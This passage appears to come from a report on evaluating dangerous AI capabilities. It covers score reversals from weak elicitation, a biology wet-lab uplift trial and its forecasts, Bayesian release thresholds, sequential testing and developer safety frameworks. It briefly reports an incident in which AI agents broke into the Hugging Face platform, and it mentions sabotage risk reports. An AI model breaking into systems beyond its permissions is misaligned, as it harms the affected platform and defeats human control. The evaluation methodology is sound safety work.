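These reversals show that all five causes are real and that their effects can be large. Better elicitation has raised the same model's score by anywhere from a few percentage points to almost the whole scale. Scoring changes have moved results by less than one point in some cases and by more than 50 in others. Given these cases, an evaluator can't be certain that a low score is off by less than 30 points.

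These reversals cannot show how often a first result is wrong, because researchers do not choose at random which tests to repeat or which repeats to publish. They tend to repeat a test when its result looks suspicious. A change from 5% to 100% merits an article, while a repeat that gives the same answer may go unreported. Google reported its counts of 21 and 22 solved challenges only because it was updating its model card.

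Selective publication can make reversals look much more common than they are. Suppose evaluators repeat 200 tests and 20 results reverse, a true rate of 10%. They publish half of the reversals but only 2% of the confirmations. The published record contains ten reversals and about four confirmations, so a reader who counted them would conclude that more than 70% of early results are wrong.

The direction of the reversals is also hard to interpret. Tools improve, so a later test of the same model will usually find more ability than an earlier one. People also look hardest for errors that support their own view of AI risk, whether underestimates or inflated scores, so the balance of published cases depends partly on who looked for them.

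This limits how an evaluator can use the cases in the formula for an uncertain elicitation gap, which uses the gap's typical size and spread. Averaging over famous reversals would overestimate both, so the evaluator would give almost no weight to any low score. The cases are more useful for deciding how much probability to give to an extreme gap and for listing the faults to check before accepting a result.

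To estimate a base rate, evaluators would need a complete list of tests and a random sample of them to repeat. For each test in the sample, they would need:

- the first result, fixed before the repeat, with the exact checkpoint, prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts
- a repeat on the same checkpoint with better elicitation and the original scoring rule
- a separate recalculation of both results under any new scoring rule
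- a note of whether the change would have moved the model across a capability threshold
- publication of every repeat, including those that changed nothing.

Even a sample of 40 randomly chosen results would be informative. If six reversed, the estimated reversal rate would be 15%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 30%. That would be enough to reject both the view that early results are almost always sound and the view that they are usually worthless. The evaluators could also use the 40 measured gaps, including the small ones, to estimate the average gap and the spread.

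Some of this information may already exist. UK AISI asks its researchers to record elicitation experiments in a standard format and to report them whether or not they helped. OpenAI's system cards sometimes contain several scores for one model on the same benchmark, and Epoch AI uses the most recent. Someone could collect all of these repeated scores, not only those that differ surprisingly, but they would cover only the models that OpenAI chose to retest.

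Missing details are a further obstacle with academic studies. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation applies only to one test configuration. If a paper does not state the model version, tools and budget, nobody can repeat the test or tell which of the five causes explains a different result. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* asks developers to disclose these conditions with every capability result. Evaluators would need the same disclosure to count reversals.

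## A biology trial that recorded forecasts, results and revised estimates

The forecasts, results and revised forecasts for one test of AI risk are all public. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran a laboratory trial to test whether AI models help beginners with the work involved in building a virus. Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them and to estimate the chance of a large disease outbreak. Three months later it told them the results and asked again. We can use the trial's data to calculate roughly how far those estimates should have moved.

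### The trial

The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience with the main laboratory techniques. Everyone first took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models. The researchers then randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety filters switched off.

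The trial consisted of 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone on five tasks. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

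The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them, compared with five of the 76 people without models. The table gives the results for each task, using figures from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* and the full trial paper. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

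| Task | Internet only | Internet and models | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was cell culture, where people with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average.

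### Nine successes and a wide interval

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so one or two more successes could have reversed the result. Two more in the group with models would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

When successes are rare, the width of the interval depends almost entirely on how many there are. The standard error of the logarithm of the risk ratio is then about

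√(1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 0.67

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here means dividing and multiplying the ratio by about 3.7, for a range of 0.21 to 2.9. The researchers' more exact method gives 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than 2.5.

The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would finish, many more than did. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large with 90% probability. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the low success rates left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 90% probability would take about 350 people per group.

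The nine successes still provide some evidence. If models make no difference, about half of the successes should come from the group with models, and if models double the success rate, about two thirds should. The next table shows how probable the actual split, four with models and five without, would be for different effects.

| True effect of models on success | Probability of the actual split | Likelihood ratio against no effect |
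|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1 |
| 1.42 times | 18% | 0.72 |
| 2.25 times | 8% | 0.32 |
| 5 times | 0.7% | 0.03 |

The trial is strong evidence against a fivefold uplift, but it hardly distinguishes a 1.42-fold uplift from none. An evaluator who initially considered no uplift and a 2.25-fold uplift equally likely should lower the probability of the 2.25-fold uplift from 50% to 24%.

### Pooling the five tasks

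After the planned analysis showed little, the researchers fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks, estimating each participant's skill and a separate effect of AI models on each task. The data now included about 280 successes on individual tasks, 150 with AI models and 129 without.

The pooled estimate for completing the three core tasks was a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Pooling reduced the ratio of the interval's upper end to its lower end from 11 to 3.4. For a new task of the same general kind, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that models help at all. The original interval also had an upper end of 2.62, but it described a different quantity.

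Pooling also changed the direction of the estimate, because the group with models did better on most single tasks. Pooling is reasonable if models help about equally with each task, but cloning may be an exception. Participants who asked the models about cloning often got the wrong DNA sequences and materials. If the true effect on cloning is close to zero, that would limit how much models help people complete the whole series of tasks, and pooling would partly hide this.

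The analysis was post hoc, meaning that the researchers designed it after seeing the results. Researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data may unintentionally pick one that gives a clearer answer, and the 95% interval does not account for that choice. As precautions, the researchers compared four versions of the model, found similar pooled estimates in all of them, and published their code. Still, the version they chose fitted the data only slightly better than one that did not pool the task effects. The 1.42 is a useful prior for the next trial, but it is weaker evidence than a result that the researchers had planned to test.

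The researchers had made other changes, such as lowering the amount of virus that counted as a success, before they knew which group each participant was in. These changes could make the task easier, but the researchers could not have chosen them to favour one group.

The same caution applies to a finding more favorable to the models. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. These are not 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. In a separate analysis of how far people got, the researchers estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

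### What the forecasters had predicted

The 77 forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the forecasters' median predictions for completing all three core tasks with the results.

| Group | Internet only | Internet and models | Second figure divided by first |
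|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. The groups were small, so the differences are uncertain, though the order stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples that Parry and colleagues redrew from their data.

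The virologists seem to have done better at forecasting how much models help. Their two medians imply an uplift of about 1.3 times, close to the pooled estimates, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. This comparison is rough, because the ratio of two medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' ratios. But it suggests that the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate beginners in general.

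The trial also contradicted some of these predictions much more clearly than others. If 27% of people with models could finish, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 would be about one in a million. If 12% of people without models could finish, the chance of seeing five or fewer among 76 would be 9%. The two medians imply a 2.25-fold uplift, which is still inside the trial's interval. So the forecasters learned that beginners rarely finish such work in eight weeks, with or without models, but learned much less about how much models help.

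These errors are the opposite of most errors on AI benchmarks, where forecasters expected too little. Applying a correction learned from benchmarks to this trial would have made the forecast worse. A METR (2026) post by a senior author of the trial argues that the baseline for beginners was valuable in itself because experts had disagreed about it so much. A future uplift of, say, 15 percentage points would now be easier to interpret.

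### The revised risk of an outbreak

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would deliberately or accidentally cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate after learning the results, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

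In odds, that is a fall of a third, from 0.00301 to 0.00200, or a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. This figure is uncertain because both medians are rounded, and before rounding the fall could have been anything from almost nothing to more than half. It also depends on the sample, since a footnote to the survey gives 0.2% as the starting median of all 77 forecasters. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best made a slightly larger proportional cut, from 0.18% to 0.10%.

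The trial results may not have caused all of the change. Before the second survey, forecasters had also seen one another's predictions, and people often move toward a group's view. Their estimates did become much more similar. Three months of other news could also have affected the estimates. A better design would show every forecaster the group's predictions but give the trial results to only a random half.

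Whether a fall of a third is too large depends on the share of the risk that comes from beginners who use AI models. Call this share f, and suppose that the risk from beginners is proportional to their success rate in the laboratory. If the expected rate drops from 27% to 5%, this part of the risk falls by about four fifths, and the total risk falls by about 0.8 × f. A fall of a third is therefore too large if f is below about 40%.

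The forecasters probably reacted too strongly to the trial. The forecast covered laboratory accidents and releases by trained scientists, and a trial with beginners provides little evidence about either. The trial also tested models from 2025, while the forecast was for 2028.

Their answers to another question suggest otherwise. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026. The median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of the group with models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. The drop from roughly the success rate they had predicted to the actual rate should therefore have cut their estimate by more than half. However, medians from different questions need not be consistent, and a forecaster who had already thought 5% quite possible would have had less reason to revise.

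An earlier survey shows a similar gap between planned and actual revisions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By early 2025, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on similar questions, yet the median in the first survey by Parry and colleagues was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people about somewhat different events, and some of the hypothetical abilities may not have appeared. But if experts had fully believed their own conditional forecasts, one would expect a higher median in the later survey.

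### A larger uplift on computer-based tasks

A study published in the same month as the trial found a much more alarming result with many of the same AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 beginners biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They reported that beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

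The interval is for the odds of a correct answer. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. On a test about human pathogens, people with models scored 41%, compared with 10% for people without them. Beginners with models beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies, since this interval begins about where the trial's ends. But the studies measured different things. In the computer study, a model could often supply the whole answer, which the beginner only had to recognise and submit. Models working alone often scored higher than beginners using them. In the laboratory, participants had to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something had gone wrong, and succeed at every stage. Both groups in the trial said YouTube was more helpful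 than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

The one computer-based test that showed no uplift supports part of this explanation. In this long virology exercise, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper. People without models scored 58%, and people with them scored 53%. A model's ability to find information was less useful when everyone already had the main source. However, an omission in the instructions makes this test harder to interpret.

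The larger uplift may also depend on who took part. Although the study collected many answers, ten people produced all of those on six of the eight sets of tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another ten beginners might have gained noticeably more or less. Some participants also had experience in evaluating or prompting models.

The trial may have understated what a more skilled user could get from the same models. Four in ten participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment can help a model diagnose it. According to the METR post, outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, participants who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so practice alone may not have brought them to the level of a more skilled user.

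In a November 2026 study for SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. They also found that advice had become more accurate by 2026. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and assembly method for cloning, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones.

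This makes the trial a weaker guide to current models. After learning the results, the forecasters expected only 7% of the group with models to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If bad advice on cloning held many people back in 2025, those forecasts may be too low. But better advice may still help less in the laboratory than on a computer. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that found this gap among working researchers.

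An evaluator can accept both studies by keeping separate estimates of uplift for planning and for laboratory work. A single average uplift of about two would describe neither kind of work. A large uplift in finding and interpreting information would matter most to someone who already has laboratory skills, and neither study tested such people.

### How people react to weak and strong evidence

In experiments by psychologists and economists, people usually revise their beliefs too little, but most of those experiments used fairly strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2024) tested a wider range of evidence strengths.

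Researchers told 500 people about two decks of cards with different proportions of diamonds and spades. A computer picked one deck at random and showed participants a card from it, and they estimated the probability that the card came from each deck. The card was weak evidence when the decks were almost the same, and stronger evidence the more they differed.

Nearly everyone revised in the right direction. On average, however, people treated very weak evidence as more than twice as strong as it was, and very strong evidence as only about two thirds as strong. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the formula that best fitted their answers was

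perceived strength = 0.88 × S^0.76

The table converts this back into likelihood ratios.

| True likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio implied by the average answer |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.1 |
| 9 | 5.0 |
| 20 | 7.6 |

Augenblick and colleagues explain this by supposing that people can easily tell which way evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength. People's estimates of strength therefore lean toward a typical value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. People with more practice at the task made smaller errors, as did those who did better on a short reasoning test. The same pattern appeared when the prior was not 50%, when basketball fans predicted the winner of a game, and in the prices of sports bets and stock options.

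In the security example, seven successes in ten attempts have a likelihood ratio of about 9 and should raise the chance that the model is above the threshold from 3.2% to 23%. An evaluator who reacted like the average participant would raise it only to 14%.

Weak evidence causes a different problem, because small errors compound. An evaluator would perceive a single result with a likelihood ratio of 1.3 as about 1.37. Ten independent results of that size have a combined ratio of about 14, but the formula implies that an evaluator who reacted to them one at a time would perceive a ratio of about 24. If the same evidence arrived as one result, the perceived ratio would be about 6. The exact numbers are unreliable because the formula comes from single cards, but they illustrate why evaluators should multiply the ratios on paper, especially when red-team reports arrive a few at a time.

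Other research suggests that how much people revise also depends on the question they are answering. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people revise too little when they infer a hidden fact but too much when they use the same information to forecast a future outcome. Here, the hidden fact is a model's capability and the future outcome is an outbreak in 2028. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, present a theory that predicts overreaction when a situation is complex and the evidence is noisy, as it usually is in early red-teaming.

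All three findings suggest that people would overreact when using the trial to forecast an outbreak, because the trial was weak evidence about a distant and complicated event. This fits the calculation in which a fall of a third seemed too large, but not the 30 forecasters who changed nothing. Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes ignore very weak evidence, which their theory does not cover. A median can therefore hide a mixture of people who overreacted and people who did not react, so a team of evaluators should compare each member's revision with the likelihood ratio that member wrote down before the test.

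## From a revised estimate to a release decision

Two evaluators can agree that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and still disagree about releasing it, because one of them thinks a wrong release would be far worse. The evidence should determine the probability, and the developer should then decide what to do about it by considering how bad each possible mistake would be. An evaluator who raises the estimate "to be safe" mixes these two steps. Other people will read that number as a forecast and may add a safety margin of their own.

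### The cost of each mistake

A developer can release a dangerous model or needlessly hold back a safe one. Let L be the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay. If a needless delay costs one unit, a wrong release costs L units. If q is the probability that the model is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of q × L and holding it back has an expected cost of 1 − q. Releasing is cheaper when

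q × L < 1 − q, or q/(1 − q) < 1/L

The developer should therefore release only if the posterior odds of danger are below 1/L. With L = 100, the highest acceptable probability is just under 1%. Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, Kaur derives how strong a null result must be. It has to multiply the odds by no more than

1/(L × prior odds)

Suppose evaluators give a 10% probability to a harm rate of 1%, which the developer considers dangerous, and a 90% probability to a rate of 0.5%, which it considers acceptable. The prior odds are 1 to 9. With L = 100, the null result must multiply these odds by 1/(100 × 1/9) = 0.09 or less. Each harmless answer multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, so reaching 0.09 takes 478 independent prompts with no harmful answers. The table lists the number of prompts needed for other priors and values of L.

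| Probability of danger before testing | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 142 | 599 |
| 10% | 21 | 478 | 936 |
| 50% | 458 | 915 | 1,372 |

Once any testing is needed, multiplying either L or the prior odds by ten adds about 457 prompts. The harm rate matters much more. The same example needs 4,813 prompts if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 48,000 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%. A developer who cannot decide whether L is 100 or 1,000 can run twice as many prompts, which is enough for either value. It is much harder to cover uncertainty about which harm rate is dangerous, because rates ten times lower require about ten times as many prompts.

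Nobody can measure L precisely, and it depends on whose losses count. Most victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic would be outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own losses will use a lower L than a regulator would. Delay can also harm outsiders, for example when a model could have helped defenders find flaws in their software.

L also falls if attackers can already get similar help from another company's model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) permits this argument, which it calls marginal risk analysis. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its oversight trust must both approve. This is a sensible precaution because, if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others.

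### Repeated looks at incoming data

Most acceptable models would fail a test that requires 478 harmless answers. A model with a harm rate of 0.5% gives about 2.4 harmful answers in 478 on average, and it passes only 9% of the time. Testers who see one harmful answer will often want to continue testing, and how they continue affects what the result means.

The error rates of ordinary statistical tests assume that testers fix the number of trials in advance. A model with a harm rate of 1% has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a fixed test that requires harmless answers to all 299 prompts. If testers instead restart the count after each harmful answer until they get 299 harmless answers in a row, every such model passes eventually, after about 1,900 prompts on average.

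Milder versions of this mistake are easier to make. Suppose testers use a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to compare two models with the same harm rate. If they check after each of five equal batches and stop at the first significant difference, they will report a false difference about 14% of the time. With ten batches, the figure is 19%.

A Bayesian calculation avoids this problem because it uses all the answers, and the likelihood ratio depends on how many were harmful, not on when testers checked the results. In the example, a harmful answer doubles the odds of danger, so it cancels out 138 harmless ones. Testers can update the odds after every prompt and stop when the odds fall below 1/L. That takes 478 harmless answers if there are no harmful ones, 616 if there is one and 754 if there are two. A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time needs about 1,560 prompts on average to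 pass, roughly three times as many as a run with no harmful answers.

This rule is also an anytime-valid test, meaning that its error rate holds however often testers check the results. The likelihood ratio, inverted to measure evidence for safety, starts at 1, and if the model's harm rate is really 1%, its expected value stays at 1 after every prompt. By Ville's inequality, a quantity that behaves this way and is never negative has at most a 1 in K chance of ever reaching K. Here K is about 11, so at most 9% of models with a 1% harm rate would ever pass. This guarantee does not depend on the prior, but it requires independent prompts and does not cover harms that the prompts fail to draw out.

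Testers can also use incoming results to decide what to test next. In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep a separate Beta distribution for each prompt and use these distributions to choose which prompt to repeat, so that they need fewer paid queries to reach a given precision. Suppose testers want to know how many prompts a model refuses more than half the time. They can stop repeating a prompt that the model refused in 20 of 20 attempts, but they need more attempts for one it refused in 11 of 20. They must then analyse each prompt separately, because a plain average over all the answers would give too much weight to the uncertain prompts.

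### When another round is worth the delay

More testing is worth a delay only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose the prior is still 10% and L = 100, but the developer uses red-team campaigns that succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign lowers the odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:81, a probability of 1.2%. This is still above the limit, so a developer with time for only one campaign would hold the model back whatever the result. If a second campaign also failed, the odds would fall to 1:729 and the developer could release the model.

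After one failed campaign, the expected costs, in units of a needless delay, are:

- 0.99 if the developer holds the model back without further testing
- 0.22 if it runs a second campaign and acts on the result. Of this, 0.12 comes from dangerous models that pass and 0.10 from safe models that the campaign wrongly flags.

The second campaign therefore saves 0.77 units. If a needless delay holds the model back for 60 days, that campaign is worth a wait of up to 46 days. A third campaign, after two failures, would save only 0.02 units, which justifies a wait of about a day and a half. A team whose campaigns take a week each should therefore stop after two. If L were 1,000, the team would need the third campaign, because odds of 1 in 729 would still be above the limit.

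### Adding safeguards instead of waiting

Developers often have another option, which is to release the model with extra safeguards, such as filters or checks on who may use it. Suppose these cost a fifth as much as a needless delay and prevent 90% of the harm from a dangerous model. With L = 100, the cheapest choice is then:

| Probability that the model is dangerous | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
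| Below 0.22% | Release without extra safeguards |
| 0.22% to 7.3% | Release with extra safeguards |
| Above 7.3% | Hold back |

So a developer can reasonably add safeguards to a model that it believes is probably safe. In the security example, five successes in ten attempts left a 6.8% chance that the model was above the threshold, which calls for safeguards. Seven successes left a 23% chance, which calls for holding the model back. The probabilities that call for each action depend on how well the safeguards work. If the safeguards prevent only half of the harm, the developer should hold the model back at any probability above 1.6%.

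### How current frameworks treat inconclusive results

OpenAI followed this approach with Astra when it could not rule out the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it tightened security around the model, began monitoring all use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements.

OpenAI later disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It also reported that monitoring used extra computing power equal to about 20% of the amount being monitored. Not all of this was due to Astra, because OpenAI was also responding to an incident in which its AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. These partial figures still help in estimating L, since developers rarely publish what they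 lose from a delay.

Google DeepMind sets early-warning levels below its capability thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the early-warning level for help with cyberattacks without reaching the threshold. An early warning gives a developer time to run better tests and prepare safeguards before it needs them.

Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a capability threshold. The company dropped this numerical margin in 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Its current policy recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is low, although Anthropic does not promise to meet every part of that recommendation if its competitors do not. A strong argument can use more kinds of evidence than a fixed buffer, but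 it is harder for outsiders to check.

In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. In such cases the company applies the safeguards anyway. It had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but added that it was getting harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it. The company had therefore committed to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whichever side of the threshold the model seemed to be on.

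The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice, requires companies that sign to include a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation, improvements in the model after testing, safeguards that users get around, and how accurate similar assessments have been. The chapter does not specify the margin's size. A company may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards, and assess the risk again.

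Evaluators can set this margin using the calculations in earlier sections. An uncertain elicitation gap widens the posterior, and a record of past forecasting errors shifts and widens the prior. An evaluator who has already made both adjustments should not subtract a further margin for the same errors.

### Whether precaution makes evidence irrelevant

The case for precaution is strongest when tests tend to underestimate a model's capabilities, as they do when elicitation is weak. A developer who waits for firm evidence may also have no safeguards ready when it arrives. METR notes that recent filters for chemical and biological content probably took teams of engineers months to build.

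Critics can answer that a rule of acting whenever danger "cannot be ruled out" settles the decision before any testing. Suppose the harm rates in question are 0.01% and 0.005%, and the prior probability of danger is 10%. A team with time for 5,000 prompts can lower that probability only to 8%, even if every answer is harmless. Releasing without extra safeguards would require about 78,000 harmless answers under the costs assumed above. The developer will therefore add safeguards or hold the model back whatever the team finds.

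Precaution has other drawbacks. Filters block some legitimate scientific questions. Anthropic also found that its own uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act, which had been one purpose of its thresholds. And if developers place every new model in the highest category, people can no longer use the category to tell which models are more dangerous.

The critics are right about tests that are too weak to change the decision. A developer can identify these in advance by calculating the posterior for the best and worst plausible results. If both lead to the same decision, it should look for a more discriminating test or say that it is acting on its prior and its view of the consequences. Tests that could change the decision do matter. With Astra, OpenAI took precautions first and reached a firm conclusion from further tests within four weeks. In biology,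 however, Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and still called the evidence ambiguous nine months later.

A precaution is easier to defend if the developer also states what result would end it. The EU code requires companies to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for going ahead would no longer hold. Developers could also publish the conditions under which they would remove a safeguard they added as a precaution.

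### Trials that take longer than a release

Controlled trials such as the biology trial measure uplift most directly, but they rarely fit a release schedule. According to METR, developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and deployment, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks. Four new frontier models came out while the biology trial was running.

METR's post proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, each testing several models together. Developers would still run quick tests on every release, and the trials would show how much those tests reveal about real uplift. The biology trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building a major biology benchmark, but it took four people more than a year. The post therefore argues that a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Adding another model to an existing trial is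 relatively easy.

Some frameworks already combine quick and slow assessments. Under METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a developer runs light tests each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubles and before giving the model new tools. The most capable models on the market also get a full assessment at least every six months, with a few exceptions. Anthropic lengthened its own interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter one led to rushed elicitation. It now publishes a full risk report every three to six months and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

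METR's proposal assumes that developers can reverse a release to a meaningful degree. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the developer of a closed model can tighten its filters or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

Being able to reverse a release lowers L in the decision rule. Suppose a wrong release would cause harm at a steady rate for five years if nobody could stop it. If a trial revealed the problem after six months and the developer then fixed it, only a tenth of the harm would occur. L would fall from 100 to 10, and the number of harmless answers needed in the first example would fall from 478 to 21. A developer that plans to publish the weights should use the higher L and usually wait for the trial.

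This reasoning works for harm that accumulates, such as a steady stream of minor cyberattacks, but not for an epidemic that starts in the second month, because it can't be reversed. METR acknowledges in its post that its proposal fails where the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the trials are too far apart. The proposal also fails if someone steals the weights, or if so many customers depend on the model that the developer is unwilling to restrict it.

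### What to write down before testing

Evaluators can calculate which results would change the decision before they make the first attempt. In the security example, the forecast is 30% and carries the same weight as 20 trials. If the only choices are to release the model without extra safeguards or hold it back, evaluators can list the highest number of successes in ten attempts that would still allow release. The last column uses the mixture prior, which includes a 10% chance that the forecasting method has failed.

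| L | Highest acceptable chance of being above the threshold | Most successes allowed, Beta(6, 14) | Most successes allowed, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 5 | 4 |
| 30 | 3.2% | 4 | 3 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 2 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

With L = 100, three successes, the expected result, would not be enough for release. The evaluators' Beta(6, 14) forecast gives only a 42% chance of two or fewer successes, so the developer should prepare safeguards or plan a longer test. If the model solved 12 of 40 tasks, the same 30% success rate, the chance that it is above the threshold would fall to about 0.1%.

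These cut-offs assume no elicitation gap. In the normal version of the calculation, at most three successes are allowed at L = 100 with no gap, and at most one if the evaluators expect a gap of 10 points, give or take 10.

Before testing, evaluators should therefore record:

- the prior, its sample size, and the past forecasts that justify both
- the value of L, and who chose it
- what counts as one independent trial, how many they plan, and when they will stop
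- the expected elicitation gap and how uncertain it is
- the decision that would follow from each possible result
- the faults that would invalidate the test, whether its result was good or bad.

In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures by developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. Kaur proposes that developers register their decision criteria publicly and report the loss ratio and prior odds behind them. The EU code requires part of this. Companies must estimate when their models will reach the next risk level, with ranges or probabilities and the assumptions behind them, which amounts to writing down a prior. They must also define acceptable risk in advance, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this prevents them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release.

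Anthropic's experience suggests a limit to such commitments. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance, because they could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed often. But a developer can replace its tests without changing its prior or its value of L. Before running each new test, its evaluators can write down how probable each result would be for a dangerous model and for a safe one. If testers discover an unforeseen risk, the developer can depart from its plan and publish the reason next to the original criteria.
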